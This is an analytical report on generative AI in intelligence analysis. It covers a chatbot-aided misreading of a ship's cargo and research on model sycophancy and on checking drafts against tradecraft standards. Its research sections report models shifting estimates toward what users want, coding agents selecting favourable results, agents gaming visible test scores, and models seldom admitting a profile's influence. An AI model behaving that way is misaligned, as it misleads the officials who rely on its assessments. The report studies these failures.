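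The report probably also failed standard 3, on separating information from judgment, because it didn't distinguish the information in the manifest from the chatbot's judgment that the goods were for nuclear weapons. If it had, a reader could have sent the manifest to someone familiar with the goods.

Under standard 4, the analyst should have considered other explanations. Many industrial goods have both nuclear and ordinary uses, as the aluminium tubes did, so an innocent cargo was an obvious possibility. The published accounts don't mention any discussion of alternatives in the report, but they aren't detailed enough to rule one out.

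If CNN's sources are right, the report also failed standard 8, on accuracy. But ODNI's graders do not score accuracy, and they could have given the report high marks for relevance and for a clear main message.

Standard 2, on uncertainty, is the hardest to judge, because nobody has revealed how firmly the report stated its conclusion. If it had stated a 30% chance of nuclear components on board, a commander might reasonably have sent aircraft anyway, but would have had a strong reason to ask for more checks before anyone boarded.

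The mix of sources could have made the finding look stronger than it was. Public information and intercepted communications are separate kinds of evidence, so a reader who saw both would tend to assume they confirmed each other. But if the chatbot first misread the manifest and then looked for material that fitted its reading, the extra sources only added detail to the original mistake.

### Why the format was convincing

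Military readers are used to trusting standard intelligence reports. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional report.

Readers used to have some reason to trust the standard format, because writing a report in it took time and training, and analysts who took that trouble had usually also checked their facts. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of well-checked reports follow the format but only 20% of unchecked ones do. A reader who initially thinks a report is equally likely to be checked or unchecked should become 82% confident that it was checked after seeing the format. If AI lets anyone produce the format in seconds, so that 90% of unchecked reports follow it too, the reader should stay at 50%, because the format no longer helps distinguish checked reports from unchecked ones. Readers with sensible habits can therefore become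 too trusting when polished reports become easy to produce.

Speakers at the April event warned about a related problem called automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's confident output. It can explain why the analyst believed the chatbot, but probably not why the commanders believed the report. They trusted the format and the analyst, and likely did not know that a machine had helped to write the report.

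The known facts suggest that the chatbot got the cargo wrong and that nobody checked before the report went out. They do not show that the chatbot was telling the analyst what they wanted to hear. During a war with Iran, someone looking at a suspicious ship might well have asked a leading question about nuclear components, but this does not appear in any published account.

### The debate among intelligence officers

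The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published several articles in 2026 about AI's effects on analysis. Pfaff, among the more worried contributors, argued that earlier technologies such as satellites and databases mostly gave analysts more material, while people still decided what it meant. Generative AI also proposes hypotheses, summarises evidence and builds the narrative, so it can influence how analysts define a problem before they weigh any evidence.

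The tanker trucks at Iraqi depots show why this early stage matters. If an analyst asked an AI system to explain the trucks and received four possibilities, all involving the movement of chemical weapons, the analyst could compare the four carefully and still never consider that the trucks might be fire engines. A reviewer who saw only the finished comparison might not notice that this explanation was missing.

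Pfaff expected other effects too. Analysts may give too much weight to confident prose, especially when short of time. Junior analysts may learn less if they take their drafts to a machine instead of a mentor. Analysts who rely on the same tools may drift toward the most common interpretation. In 2002, the most common interpretation among governments was that Iraq had the weapons, and it was wrong.

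She offered arguments for these effects but no measurements. One of her premises, that AI cannot think or produce new knowledge, is also weak. She cited language models' replies when asked whether they can reason, but such replies reflect a model's training and are poor evidence of its abilities. Her main point does not depend on this premise. A system that reasoned well could influence an analyst's framing even more, because the analyst would have more reason to trust it.

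Besides disclosure, Pfaff recommended training in AI's weaknesses, audit logs, reviews after mistakes, and firm requirements for dissent and alternative analysis. She also wanted analysts to use several AI models so that they would not all converge on one answer. Ellis has said that the CIA is looking for several vendors because he does not want one company's policies to limit what the agency can do. Buying from several companies would address Pfaff's concern only if analysts compared the models' answers and the models made different mistakes.

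In September the journal published two articles that were more open to handing work to AI. Martin, writing under a pen name, begins *ai and expertise* by observing that all intelligence is a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and make sense of them. An analyst who gives part of that work to an AI system is extending an existing chain of delegation.

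In the case of the ship, a commander relied on an analyst, who relied on a chatbot. People delegate safely when they know who is doing the work, can question them and have some idea of their record. The commander could have questioned the analyst, but apparently did not know that the analyst had used a chatbot. Delegating to AI could be reasonable for some tasks and reckless for others, depending on how easily someone can check the result. An analyst can check a translation against the original text in minutes, but checking a claim about what a cargo is for may require an engineer.

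In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, wants to rebuild tradecraft. He proposes six forms of "software-defined intelligence", along with new investments and policy changes. He worries that the agencies' processes are too slow for what their customers now demand, and warns that the agencies could otherwise become obsolete before they realise it. Pfaff also thinks that generative AI needs new tradecraft, but she would keep human reasoning at its centre.

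A more radical proposal, published in The Cipher Brief, would replace finished reports with an auditable log of the hypotheses analysts considered and how they judged each source. It argues that agencies are wrong to use AI just to speed up the traditional cycle of collecting, processing, analysing and distributing information, which dates from a time when information was scarce and experts were few.

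Such a log could have helped in the ship case, because anyone who opened it should have seen that the identification of the cargo came from a chatbot. But a record is useful only if it matches the reasoning behind the conclusion, and several of the matrices in the British experiment on competing hypotheses did not. A commander with aircraft already in the air is also unlikely to have time to read a log, so the agencies would still need a short summary and someone to check it against the log before it goes out.

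## Do AI-written assessments lean toward what their users want?

Outsiders can't tell whether a leading question produced the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship. But researchers can give an AI system the same evidence many times, change only the wording of the request, and check whether the conclusion changes. Several groups did this in 2026 with statistical and financial data, not intelligence reports, so their results apply to intelligence only by analogy.

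### How training rewards agreement

In an early paper on sycophancy, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined the human ratings that developers use to train language models. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), they found that raters and models trained on the raters' choices both often preferred sycophantic answers to truthful corrections.

The problem should be worse on subjects that are hard to check, and very few raters could check a claim about a foreign weapons programme. In an invented example, raters compare a correct answer that contradicts the user with a wrong one that agrees. Raters who can check the facts always choose the correct answer, but 70% of those who can't check choose the wrong one. If 60% of raters can check, raters choose the correct answer in 72% of comparisons (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3). If only 20% can check, they choose it in 44% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), and training will favour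 the wrong answer.

Training pushes the model toward whichever answer scores higher, so a slight preference among raters, such as the 56–44 split, can become a strong habit. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that making models larger and training them to follow instructions often increase sycophancy, while further training on artificial examples can reduce it.

AI companies may also have a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the AI again.

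### Beliefs, goals and tone

Suppose an official gives a model the 2002 reports on Iraq's aluminium tubes and adds, "I think these are for centrifuges." The model then changes its answer from rockets to centrifuges to match the official's belief. Most research on sycophancy is about this kind of change, which is not always a mistake. If the official is a centrifuge engineer, their belief is some evidence about what the tubes are for.

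Now suppose the official writes, "I need to show that these are for centrifuges." This is a preference cue because it reveals the conclusion the official wants but gives no evidence for it. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, call a shift in response to such a cue "goal-conditioned analytical sycophancy". They warn that a model's answers could shift when a user mentions a goal even if they don't shift when a user states a belief, which is what the usual tests of sycophancy measure. A low rate of sycophancy in a developer's tests is therefore reassuring only if the tests included users' goals.

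A model can also keep its conclusion but change its tone. It might still write that the tubes are probably for rockets while calling the case for centrifuges "striking", or it might surround a solid finding with caveats. Readers may then get the wrong impression even if every fact is correct, as happened when analysts called Curveball's reporting "credible" and meant only that it was technically plausible.

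### Measuring the lean

Researchers measure whether a model leans toward what its user wants by giving it the same evidence with cues favoring opposite conclusions, then comparing its answers. They need many runs because a model can give different answers to the same request. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 copies of one AI agent test the same six hypotheses on the same stock market data. The copies chose different measures and got noticeably different results, even though nobody had asked for a particular answer.

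Suppose a model reads a file on a suspicious factory 200 times for a user who hopes it makes nerve agent, and 200 times for a user who hopes it doesn't. It answers "yes" in 62% of the first set of runs and 38% of the second. The gap is 24 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 200) = 0.095

or about 10 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 14 and 34 points, and chance is a poor explanation for it. With only 20 runs for each user, the margin would be about 30 points, and the same gap could easily be an accident.

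Some researchers instead count how often the answer changes. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), which concerns faults in software, calls this the decision flip rate. The rate can mislead if the model's answers vary even when the cue stays the same. In the factory example, two runs with opposite cues would disagree 53% of the time, but two with the same cue would disagree 47% of the time.

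Researchers also can't tell from the gap which user got the distorted answer. To find out, they need runs with neutral wording and, ideally, a question whose answer they know. A model that answered "yes" 95% of the time to both users would show no gap and could still be wrong, as most governments were about Iraq's weapons.

### Hospital mergers with a known answer

Allen and Peterson invented their data, so they knew the right answer. Their file contained about 14,500 prices covering five years at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. They made the mergers raise prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and have no effect in three other departments. The average effect across all six was 4.17%. The increases built up over months, amid seasonal swings and random shocks, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. A competent analysis of the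 whole period would show an average increase of around 2%, and an excellent one would also show the delay and the differences between departments.

The researchers then tested fourteen models with three requests, which began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger", "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" and "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". Each model answered each request 30 times, or 15 times for Google's models, which were expensive to run. The researchers repeated everything with the same numbers relabelled as shop revenue, which gave 2,160 answers in total. GPT-5.2, itself one of the fourteen, extracted the findings from all the answers without being told which model or request had produced them. A research assistant checked 46 answers and almost always agreed with the findings GPT-5.2 had extracted.

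| Company | Models tested | Singled out for a large drop when the user wanted no effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, o3, o4-mini | GPT-5.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet and the 4.5 versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| xAI | Grok-4, Grok-4 Fast Reasoning | Grok-4 |

The four models in the last column were also among the most accurate under neutral wording. Across all fourteen, the most accurate models under neutral wording were often the ones whose answers moved furthest when someone pushed them. Newer models tended to be more accurate but easier to sway. The pattern was similar in the shop data and when the researchers scored each answer out of nine for its methods and findings together.

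Allen and Peterson suggest that the same skill may explain both results. A capable model can analyse the data in more defensible ways, which helps it find the right analysis but also gives it more ways to reach the result the user wants. It may also be better at inferring what that result is. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues found a similar pattern when users pressed coding agents to raise a visible test score. Stronger agents more often took shortcuts that raised the score without improving performance on a hidden test. GPT-5.4 did so in 97.1% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 64.7%.

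But part of the trade-off may come from how Allen and Peterson measured steadiness. They divided each model's drop by its neutral estimate:

shift = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

An accurate model whose estimate falls from 2% to zero has a shift of 1, while a poor model that starts at an inflated 20% and falls by the same two points has a shift of only 0.1, so it looks far steadier. The researchers' charts of the raw estimates also show large drops for the four leading models, so those models did lean toward what users wanted. The claim that weaker models lean less is less certain. The sample is also small, with fourteen models from four companies, and all of them now have successors.

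A sceptic could add that "I want to show" is an instruction, and that someone who asks a lawyer for the best case that prices did not rise does not expect a balanced answer. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present its findings charitably or suggest other analyses, but should not change its estimate. They compare a model that does to a calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 because the user said they needed a 5. Their reply seems right for assessments, because an official who receives the number usually does not know what the analyst typed.

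The cue was not always harmful. When the user wanted to find an effect, the leading models were more likely to account for the delay in price rises, which was the better method. They probably did so because it makes the effect look larger, but the user would have had no way to tell whether the models chose the method for that reason or because it was better.

### Coding agents that search for a result

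Researchers can get a false result without inventing any data if they try many analyses and report only the one that looks statistically significant, a practice called p-hacking. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (February 2026), Samuel Asher and colleagues tested whether AI coding agents would do this. They gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run their own programs, data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, and combined two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure.

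Balani and Panda (2026) write in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary requests and refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when a request described trying different analyses as a way to report uncertainty, the agents did so systematically and returned inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where the study's design left more choices open.

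The agents may have recognised the purpose of such a request. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) reports tests of eight other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When asked, the models identified 91% of the most disguised requests as misconduct, but they refused only 33% of them. An agency therefore can't assume that a model able to identify a slanted task will object to it.

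In June 2026, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues tested the same two agents, now running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. The agents were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied. Most of the human teams' analyses had found no clear effect. Each agent worked through the question 20 times with each of three wordings.

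| Wording | Claude Code: runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex: runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| The agent is a social scientist who believes the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief made little difference, and the small increases could be due to chance. The instruction to select favourable results changed Claude Code's verdict almost every time but hardly changed its calculations. The share of its estimates that clearly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

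The agent reached the new verdict mostly by not setting a rule in advance for what would count as support. Under neutral wording, 11 of its 20 research plans included such a rule, for example that four of six measures had to point clearly the same way. With the instruction, only eight did. Of the 12 plans without a rule, at least ten led to a verdict of support. In another run, the agent stated after seeing the results that 16 of 18 estimates pointing in the right direction was enough, whether or not each was statistically significant.

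This pattern is worrying for intelligence because many consumers read only the key judgments. A reviewer who checked Claude Code's figures would have found little wrong with them. The slant was in the sentence that drew a conclusion from them, much as the agencies in 2002 went from scattered signs to the flat statement that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons.

The human teams behaved differently from the AI agents. Teams whose members opposed immigration reported slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams, but two of 24 teams in each group declared the hypothesis supported. No one had told the human teams to pick favourable results, so they can be fairly compared only with the agents that received a stated belief.

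### Harsh and hopeful readings

Balani and Panda ran an experiment in September 2026 to measure factual errors separately from slanted tone. They gave a model they do not name a summary of statistical results and asked it to explain them. Of the four versions of the summary, one showed a real effect, one showed an apparent difference explained by the length of the texts under study, one showed no effect in a large sample, and one had too little data to tell. The researchers combined each version with four wordings and collected 30 answers for each combination, 480 in all. An AI reviewer that had the correct interpretation then judged each answer's accuracy and tone.

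| Results the model received | Neutral request | Find any sign of significance | Be brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | Facts 0%, tone 0% | Facts 3%, tone 47% | Facts 97%, tone 100% |
| Difference explained by text length | Facts 0%, tone 7% | Facts 0%, tone 13% | Facts 0%, tone 83% |
| No effect, large sample | Facts 0%, tone 0% | Facts 0%, tone 90% | Facts 7%, tone 100% |
| Too little data to tell | Facts 3%, tone 3% | Facts 100%, tone 97% | Facts 70%, tone 100% |

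Each percentage is the share of answers that contained a distortion. A fourth wording, which asked for complete honesty, caused few problems, though 13% of the resulting answers about the small sample got the facts wrong.

Users could most easily push the model toward excessive doubt. When asked for brutal criticism of a real effect, it nearly always concluded that the effect was suspect, citing the sample size or results that looked too uniform. A user who wants to dismiss an unwelcome finding could get such an answer without asking for anything false.

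The 100% figure for the small sample needs more careful interpretation, because the model did not flatter the user with the wanted result. Most of these answers instead erred by stating too confidently that there was no positive effect, when the data could not show whether there was one.

The reviewer's labels are also doubtful. The reviewer was supposed to mark an answer for tone only if its conclusion was still essentially correct, but in some groups it marked almost every answer for faults of both fact and tone. The table is therefore better evidence of when the answers changed than of how much of the change was in fact and how much in tone.

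The second row is the most encouraging. When the summary contained a good alternative explanation, the model never got the facts wrong, whatever the user wanted. If the same holds for intelligence, a file that included the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket might have protected a model from a leading question about the tubes, but the analysts who most needed those dimensions did not have them.

### Preferences in the background

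Users don't always state their wishes in the request, but many AI systems keep notes on a user's past behaviour and opinions and use them when answering. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, tested how such notes affect answers to financial questions.

For each question, they wrote a profile of a user whose beliefs and preferences conflicted with the correct answer, and added it to the request. In separate tests, they pushed back after the model answered, either by telling it that it was wrong or by proposing a different answer. The table gives the results for questions from a collection called FinanceBench. For pushback, it shows the worse of the two results.

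| Model | Correct with no pressure | Correct after pushback | Correct with a contrary profile | Answers admitting the profile's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% | 26% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 83% | 83% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 41% |
| GLM-4.7 | 81% | 70% | 27% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 66% | 32% | 30% |
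| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 74% | 27% | 23% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for an eighth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy stayed at 80% or more when neutral text was added instead of a profile, so the extra text did not cause the drop.

GPT-5.2 never gave in to open disagreement, but its score fell 38 points when it had access to a profile. A supervisor who tested it only by arguing with it would have thought it reliable. The models also seldom acknowledged the profile's influence, and sometimes did so even less often when they found the profile with a memory tool. On a second, harder set of financial tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 65% to 54% with such a tool, and it never acknowledged that the profile had affected its answer. Another AI model judged whether the responses acknowledged this influence, so the exact rates are uncertain.

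The researchers designed each of these profiles to contradict a particular answer, which made for an unusually hard test. An ordinary official's notes would rarely bear so directly on the question. But an intelligence agency might unintentionally supply similar cues if it gave its AI system a record of each consumer's interests to make reports more relevant.

The results also complicate Allen and Peterson's claim about capable models, because a model's accuracy without pressure evidently doesn't determine how much accuracy it loses under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were the most accurate without pressure and kept the most accuracy when they received a contrary profile. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate without pressure but did worst when it received a contrary profile.

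### Why the results conflict

Whether a user only mentions a view or asks for support for it probably makes the biggest difference. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with six models and ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each request stated a belief and asked a yes-or-no question. Some also told the model to focus on evidence for the belief, or against it. The requests came in opposite pairs, so a model unaffected by the wording would go along with it exactly 50% of the time.

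When given only a stated belief, the models went along with it 47% to 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it had no effect. With an explicit instruction, the rate ranged from 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84% for Gemini 3 Pro. The instruction swayed answers even on the angles of a triangle, where the rate was 75%. At that rate, a model that otherwise answered correctly would have followed the instruction over the fact in about half the cases where the two conflicted. Some models justified the change by bringing in curved surfaces, where the angles do not add up to 180 degrees.

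This fits the small effect of a stated belief on Alizadeh's agents and the large effect of "I want to show" on Allen and Peterson's models. It does not fit the results for the financial profiles, which contained no instruction. But those profiles were much more specific than a general opinion about immigration, and the models may have treated them as guidance on what the user needed.

Another conflict may come largely from how the studies measured estimates. Allen and Peterson found that estimates moved, while Alizadeh and colleagues found that only the verdict did. But Allen and Peterson recorded the main figure in each report, and Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the analyses an agent ran, about 53 per run for Claude Code under neutral wording. If an agent runs dozens of analyses and puts the most welcome one first, its main figure will shift but its average won't, so both groups could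 have seen the same behaviour. The later agents also ran newer models at high effort settings, which may have made their calculations steadier.

More reasoning does not reliably prevent sycophancy. Adas and colleagues found almost no difference between medium and high reasoning settings. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning reduces sycophancy, but that models that remain sycophantic often give plausible justifications containing calculation errors or one-sided arguments. An analyst who reads such reasoning to check a conclusion may then find the conclusion more convincing.

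### How this differs from politicisation

Nobody can dismiss a language model from a job, as Gabbard dismissed the National Intelligence Council's leaders. Allen and Peterson point out that their models leaned even though they had no careers, theories or reputations to protect. Removing political pressure on analysts would therefore not remove the lean from their software.

Models also have fewer safeguards than human analysts against leaning toward what their users want. The CIA analysts who resisted pressure over Iraq and al-Qaeda had professional pride, colleagues who would notice a change of position, and an ombudsman they could complain to. A model that starts each task afresh may have no earlier position to defend, and it does not report pressure to an ombudsman.

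Human analysts usually infer what a consumer wants from meetings, speeches and the questions they receive. A model can get a cue from every request, often one the user didn't mean to give. For example, an analyst who suspects that trucks are carrying chemical weapons will naturally ask the model for signs of chemical weapons, which can give it a cue even if the analyst expects that answer without wanting it.

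Batista and Griffiths explain why this can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the trucks carry chemical weapons and asks a model for relevant reports. The model picks four that support the idea, each twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. If the analyst treats them as a fair sample, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 24:1, or 96%. A colleague who starts at 40% and gets four equally strong reports against the idea from the same file will fall to 4%. Neither has learned anything about the trucks, because the model chose the reports to match what each already thought.

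In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. Only 5.9% found the rule when GPT-5.1 supplied further examples as it normally would, compared with 29.5% when the examples came from a random list. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. A number puzzle is very different from an intelligence assessment, but the users had no stake in any particular answer, so wishful thinking can't explain the result.

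The same lean can reach many people at once. Human analysts differ in temperament and politics, and some of their biases cancel out. A single model may serve thousands of analysts, and those who share an expectation are likely to word their questions alike. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly another profession has taken up AI. Of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in early 2026, 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents. If several agencies had used one model in 2002, their agreement about the tubes might have looked like independent confirmation even if it came from asking the same system similar questions.

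A model's lean is, in one respect, much easier to study than politicisation. Investigators of the Iraq estimate had to ask analysts whether pressure had affected them, and the analysts may not have known. With a saved file and a copy of the model, an investigator could run the same request 200 times with each of two opposite cues about what the user wants and measure the difference.

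## Can AI be made to meet the analytic standards, and can AI check whether it has?

Even if an agency can't stop a model from favoring its user's views, it could still require the model's drafts to meet ICD 203 and use another model to check them. The CIA already wants its AI "coworkers" to compare drafts with tradecraft standards. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapted a Department of Homeland Security form for grading human analysis so that users could score an AI system from 0 to 3 on each of the directive's nine tradecraft standards.

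*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the analytic standards, on separating information from judgment and on alternatives. For example, if a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report those facts, with a citation, before suggesting that the suspect was trying to shake off surveillance. If it wrote only that the suspect drove "evasively", the reader would get a judgment in place of the facts. For each alternative explanation, the tool should also show why the case for it is weaker. McMahon, a US government analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, thought AI tools might well be able to do all this and recommended an experiment to find out.

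In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an undated research proposal, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing asked how anyone could verify that a language model's work is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources. They noted that the same input can produce different outputs and that the model may invent sources. Nobody appears to have published a direct answer. Research on related tasks gives a partial one, which depends on what the checker has to know.

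| Standard | Software can largely check | An AI reviewer can judge in part | Needs facts from outside the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Whether each citation supports its claim | – | Whether the source is honest and well placed |
| 2. Uncertainty | Whether probability words come from the scale | Whether the stated reasons explain the doubt | Whether events happen as often as the words imply |
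| 3. Distinctions | – | Whether the text presents an inference as a fact | – |
| 4. Alternatives | – | Whether the text treats plausible rivals fairly | – |
| 5. Relevance | – | Whether the text answers the question | What the consumer has to decide |
| 6. Argument | – | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | – |
| 7. Consistency | Whether a judgment differs from earlier ones | Whether the text explains the change | – |
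| 8. Accuracy | – | Whether a judgment is clear enough to test | Whether it is true |
| 9. Visual information | – | Whether a chart makes the message clearer | – |

### Citations, probability words and earlier reports

Citation checking is the best developed of these tests. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. A program splits a report into sentences, pairs each one with its citations and fetches every cited page. One test checks whether the link works, and a language model judges whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the specific claim.

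The researchers used this procedure on reports that 14 models wrote in answer to research questions. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the claims in only 39% to 77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on this last measure fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Asking for a more thorough report could therefore have made the report an analyst received less reliable.

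The scoring was strict, because the checker failed any claim whose support was uncertain and applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Other tests give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research tool to 94% for Claude with web search, and another in which the best system scored only 65% on citation quality. The highest figure, 96%, is for a system for analysing open sources, reviewed in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026). The system's developer tested it on a private, carefully selected collection of documents, so it is unlikely to do as well on a messy file.

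Many research tools divide the work among several AI agents, and a claim can lose its source as it passes from one to the next. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three such systems. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in no more than 15% of the sentences sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that turned search results into notes made mistakes in 71%. Its main fault was making statements that its material did not support, while the agent that wrote the final report mostly made citation errors. The share of supported claims rose by 5% when the researchers told the agent that assembled the final report to avoid uncited information and gave it passages from the original sources instead of another agent's notes.

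The checkers make mistakes too. The one Hirsch and colleagues built agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. An imperfect checker can still save a lot of work. If 10 of a report's 100 citations were bad, for example, and a checker caught nine of them but also wrongly flagged nine good ones, an analyst would have to open 18 sources instead of 100, and one bad citation would be missed. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that small specialised programs match large AI reviewers at this task for a fraction of the price.

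Even simpler software can check probability words. It can search for terms on ODNI's scale, flag vague words such as "may", and flag any sentence that contains both a likelihood and a confidence level, but it can't determine whether "likely" should have been "unlikely".

To check consistency, software would find the agency's last judgment on the same question, compare it with the new one and flag any difference that the new text doesn't explain. This might have been the most useful automatic check in 2002. It would have caught the change from saying Iraq "could have" biological weapons to saying it "has" them, and the fivefold rise in the upper estimate of its chemical stockpile. Someone would then have had to ask what new information justified these changes.

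### Alternatives, logic and inference

When a judgment takes more than matching text, developers use an AI reviewer, a language model that grades or criticises a text. They usually break quality down into many small questions. In *DailyReport* (2026), a test of AI search tools, the reviewer checks logic separately from factual claims. It extracts the analytical passages and gives each one 1 if the conclusion follows from the stated evidence, 0.5 if there are minor gaps, and 0 if the reasoning is largely unsupported. Such a reviewer could have flagged that "Iraq used such trucks for chemical weapons in the Gulf War" does not establish what the trucks were carrying in 2002.

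The test closest to intelligence work concerns military planning. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models the documents for ten invented crises and asked for the brief that a planning staff writes before anyone proposes a course of action. Experts had listed 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, some of which were errors to avoid, such as treating a moderate-confidence finding as confirmed. An AI reviewer, GPT-5.6, checked each brief against the requirements without seeing the documents, and had to quote evidence for every failure.

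Four human planners graded a sample of 190 of these items. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The AI reviewer's kappa with the planners' majority verdict was 0.54, while the planners averaged 0.43 with one another. This comparison favors the reviewer, because a majority verdict varies less than one person's. In a fairer comparison, adding the reviewer to the panel as a fifth grader barely changed overall agreement, which went from 0.42 to 0.41. The AI was about as reliable as another expert, though the experts themselves often disagreed.

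The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across models, briefs met 58% of the requirements whose answer appeared in a single document but only 33% of those that called for an inference. About 60% of the failures were outright omissions. The reviewer could find the omissions because experts had already listed what each brief should contain. Nobody has such a list for a new intelligence question, so an AI reviewer would have to identify any missing alternative itself, as human graders must.

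Software may help more once someone has supplied the alternatives. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that marks how each piece of evidence bears on two opposed judgments. In a demonstration with five public reports on the supply of rare-earth magnets, the tool showed that much of the evidence described problems common to both judgments and did not indicate whether the shortage would end within five years. Readers of the Iraq estimate needed to know that much of its evidence also failed to distinguish between the alternatives, but one demonstration can't show how often the tool would identify such evidence correctly.

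An AI reviewer's strictness also depends heavily on its instructions and the model it uses. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten models on simpler tasks, including marking answers right or wrong. Overall accuracy seldom changed much, but more detailed instructions reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. An agency that switched its reviewer to a different model could therefore see its compliance scores rise or fall sharply without any change in its reports.

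*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies two assumptions behind ICD 203, that the standards capture good reasoning and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Even a perfectly consistent reviewer would not show that either assumption is true.

### Source credibility and accuracy

A citation checker would have approved much of what the agencies wrote about Curveball, because his reports described mobile factories. It would have needed his travel records or an interview with his former employer to discover that he was lying. Experts also struggle to detect false reports when they have only the text. Palmieri and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten professionals who hunt for computer intrusions read real threat reports and fake ones written by an AI. They judged most of the fakes to be true, and were as likely to believe the fakes as the real reports.

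The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has a programme called REASON aimed at this kind of failure. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), which introduced the programme, cited Curveball. According to IARPA's *REASON*, the software should work like a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. As an analyst writes, it would point out relevant evidence the analyst hasn't considered, including contrary evidence, and help determine which explanation has the strongest support. It is not meant to write the reports itself. A separate team was to test whether analysts who used it wrote better reports.

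IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on the technology and warned that success was not guaranteed. Teams had until May 2023 to submit proposals, so the work may well continue into 2027. IARPA does not appear to have published any results, so it is impossible to say whether the approach works. The software would probably have had mixed success with Curveball. It could have brought the satellite images of the wall to more analysts' attention, but it could not have found a warning that someone gave over lunch and nobody entered in a database.

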